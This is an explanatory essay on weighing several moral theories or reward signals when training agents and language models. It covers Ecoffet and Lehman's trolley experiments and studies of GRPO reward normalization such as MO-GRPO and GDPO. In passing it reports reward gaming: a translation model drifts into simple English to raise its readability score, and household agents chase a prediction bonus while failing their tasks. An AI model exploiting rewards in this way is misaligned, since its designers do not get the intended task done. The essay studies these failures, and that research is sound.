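In the simplest of their environments, a runaway trolley crosses a small grid towards X people, where X varies between 1 and 10. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander instead. Under a utilitarian theory, harm to anyone counts, so diverting the trolley has a value of −1 and doing nothing has a value of −X. Under a deontological theory, only harm that the agent causes counts, so diverting the trolley still has a value of −1 but doing nothing has a value of 0.

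An agent that maximises a plain weighted sum, with a credence of *c* in utilitarianism, diverts the trolley away from X people when *c*(X − 1) is greater than 1 − *c*, or when *c* is above 1/X. With five people on the track, the threshold is 20%. Multiplying the deontological values by ten raises it to 71%. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions, and the change of units strongly affected what the agents did.

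Ecoffet and Lehman's first remedy, Nash voting, gives each theory a fixed budget of votes for the whole episode. Each theory has its own neural network, which draws on this budget to vote for or against each action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to get as much value as it can for its own theory, so rescaling a theory's values doesn't give it more votes. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to Nash's bargaining rule.

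The second remedy, variance voting, uses variance normalization. The agent estimates how good each action is according to each theory, and averages the variance of those estimates over all situations it encounters. This is a broad normalization, so the stakes can still differ from one episode to the next. Variance voting also follows from the first remedy under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose the networks must vote in proportion to their theories' true preferences, and each vote uses up its square from a network's budget. The largest votes that fit within the budget are then the theory's variance-normalized values.

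The table gives the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley, calculated from the payoffs as if each episode were a single choice. The trained agents followed the same pattern.

| Method | 2 people on the track | 5 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Weighted sum, deontological values × 10 | 91% | 71% | 53% |
| Fixed budget of votes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
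| Variance voting | 84% | 57% | 37% |
| Variance voting, with a "doomsday" option | 97% | 89% | 78% |

### The weakness in each remedy

When the networks face only one decision under the fixed budget, both spend all their votes on it. Their votes therefore don't reflect the stakes, and the theory with more credence always wins, however many people are on the track. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the networks didn't yet know the stakes of the second, they saved some votes if the first mattered little, and the number of people began to affect the result.

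The fixed budget also prevented compromise. In another environment, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

| Option | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Under the fixed budget, the agents almost never diverted the trolley, although that is the obvious compromise when X is large. The network with more credence could always secure the action it ranked highest. Under variance voting, the agents chose the compromise over a wide range of credences. By the same simplified calculation, they would choose it when credence in utilitarianism is between 31% and 80% if X is 5, and between 14% and 80% if X is 10.

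Variance voting fails when the agent can also trigger a disaster, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one. No agent ever chose this option, but it increases the spread of the utilitarian values much more than that of the deontological values. Variance voting therefore scales the utilitarian values down, and the agent does nothing in many cases where it diverted the trolley before the option was added. Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the option would return if a third theory, even one with a tiny credence, favored the disaster.

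Another difficulty arises only when the agent learns, because it measures variance over the situations it meets, and those depend on what it does. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which two equally credible theories disagree about which of two routes to take. When the agent takes the second theory's route, the first theory's variance is 1,252 and the second's is 1,300, so each unit of the first theory's utility counts slightly more and the agent switches to the first theory's route. On that route the second theory has the smaller variance, so the agent switches back, and it never settles. A scale fixed in advance would avoid the cycle, but someone would have to choose it.

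These are small demonstrations. Ecoffet and Lehman trained one agent for each variant, and where training was unstable, they picked the result that looked closest to an equilibrium.

### How one reward drowns another

Since 2025, people who train language models have faced the same problem in practice. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

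When there are several rewards, engineers usually add them and normalize the total. This doesn't put the rewards on a common scale, because it divides them all by the same number. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward with the larger spread then dominates. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a correlation of 0.98 with the second and only 0.20 with the first. The paper's alternative applies variance normalization to each reward separately, over the sampled answers, and then adds the results, which makes both correlations 0.71.

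Suppose a model has to translate a sentence into easily readable Japanese, and we reward it for accuracy and readability. The scores below are invented, but they resemble ones from the experiments.

| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | Normalizing the total | Normalizing each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful translation | 0.70 | 0.4 | −0.97 | 0.03 |
| Plainer translation | 0.68 | 0.6 | 0.28 | **0.73** |
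| Loose translation | 0.62 | 0.5 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| Simple English | 0.56 | 0.9 | **1.52** | 0.14 |

The readability scores vary more than three times as much as the accuracy scores, so normalizing the total mostly rewards readability. An answer that isn't in Japanese then scores highest. Normalizing each reward separately gives the plainer translation the highest score.

Ichihara and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. When they normalized the total reward, the model's readability score in Japanese rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and some of its translations were in simple English. When they normalized each reward separately, readability rose slightly to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's 36% of the time after training on the normalized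 total and 69% of the time after separate normalization. In a test on Chinese, 69% of the answers were not in Chinese after training on the normalized total, compared with 6% after separate normalization and 15% before any training.

Most of the difference between the two methods disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues improved the reward by adding a large penalty for answers in the wrong language. The share of such answers fell to about 1% under both methods, and the judge preferred the trained model 72% of the time with the total reward normalized and 74% with each reward normalized separately.

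### Whether separate normalization works better in general

In *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same method for a different reason. When one of two answers earns neither of two rewards, GRPO gives the pair the same values, −0.71 and 0.71, whether the other answer earns one reward or both. Normalizing the rewards separately doubles these values to −1.41 and 1.41 when the other answer earns both, so that answer has more effect on training. GDPO then normalizes the sums again across the whole batch of prompts to keep training stable.

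In their main test, models learned to call software tools. One reward, either 0 or 1, depended on the call's format, and the other, between −3 and 3, depended on whether the call was correct. Normalizing the two rewards separately improved both accuracy and format. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a later version of the benchmark, and *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on programming tasks with seven rewards, all between 0 and 1 before weighting. The table shows average accuracy.

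| Test | Parameters | Total normalized | Each reward normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 30.18% | 32.81% |
| | 3 billion | 39.20% | 40.87% |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 32.55% | 33.82% |
| | 3 billion | 36.27% | 35.58% |
| Programming, Hu and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| | 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| | 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% |
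| | 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% |

The advantage is much less consistent outside the paper that proposed the method. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on a small budget, lists it among the ideas that failed. Hu and colleagues' own method had the highest average at every size. It leaves the rewards' relative scales alone and changes only the number that divides the total, which affects how strongly the model learns from each prompt. Some of the gains attributed to a fairer balance between rewards may therefore come from the size of the training steps.

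Liu and colleagues also found that weights are an unreliable way to set priorities. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments), with one reward for a correct answer and one for keeping to the limit. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The model learned the easier objective first, whatever its weight. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. On problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, this raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

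### Small differences at full strength

Normalizing each reward separately within each group of answers is a narrow normalization. It gives a reward the same influence on every prompt where the answers' scores differ, however slightly. An example from He and colleagues shows the danger with four answers. We can reconstruct it by supposing that only the first answer earns a reward of 1 for something the model is still learning. On a second reward, which the model has almost mastered, the first answer scores 0.05 below average, the second 0.05 above, and the others exactly average. The first answer should clearly win. But normalizing turns its advantage on the first reward into 1.73 and its tiny shortfall on the second into −1.41, for a total of 0.32. The second answer gets −0.58 and 1.41, for a total of 0.84, and wins.

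Normalizing the total can cause the same trouble. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, only the bonus differed between them, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled those differences up to full size, whatever coefficient the designer had chosen for the bonus. At each coefficient tested (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), the agents ended up predicting their surroundings almost perfectly but completing at most 1% of the tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored normal performance.

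Several remedies give rewards unequal influence. A method by He and colleagues gives more weight to rewards that still vary a lot relative to their average, and *DVAO* (2026) to those with a larger variance. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to rewards whose average is close to the maximum. This beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics problems.

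Another option is to fix the scale in advance. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) measures each reward's mean and standard deviation on the starting model's answers and uses those values throughout training. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a fixed scale, which prevented the collapse into readable non-translations almost as well as rescaling for every group. They concluded that a reasonable scale is what matters, but warned that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make training unstable.

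Designers can multiply the rewards instead of adding them. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of recommendations, rescales each objective to the same range over the sampled lists, raises each result to the power of its weight, and multiplies them. Apart from a small minimum score, this ranks the lists as a weighted Nash product would, with the worst sampled score on each objective as the disagreement point. The rescaling therefore makes almost no difference, since Nash's rule doesn't depend on the scales.

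### A designer in place of the rivals

In all these systems, one designer chooses the objectives, the weights and the measure of success, and needs no other party's agreement. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a designer who uses the training library TRL can switch to separate normalization with a single setting. If the readability reward in the translation experiment had belonged to a rival agent, that agent would have preferred the method that raised its score to 0.90 over the one that raised it to 0.69.

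Ichihara and colleagues can call the first result a failure because they wanted a translation, and neither reward fully captured that aim. Ecoffet and Lehman likewise used their own sense of which compromises were reasonable. Two merging AIs have no further purpose by which to judge the result. The experiments therefore show that the choice of scale can completely change what a system does, but not which scale is fair to the parties.

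Comparing the trained models with the untrained one comes closer to a merger, if we treat the untrained model as the disagreement point. In the Llama experiment on Japanese, separate normalization improved both accuracy and readability, while normalizing the total reduced accuracy. A party that cared only about accuracy would have refused to normalize the total. But separate normalization doesn't guarantee a gain for everyone. When Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model on two conflicting rewards, for general quality and for keeping to a suitable length, the quality reward fell from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length reward rose from 0.42 to 0.44. They counted this as a success because they thought a model should stay close to where it started when its objectives conflict, but rivals that could stay where they started without merging would have little reason to merge.
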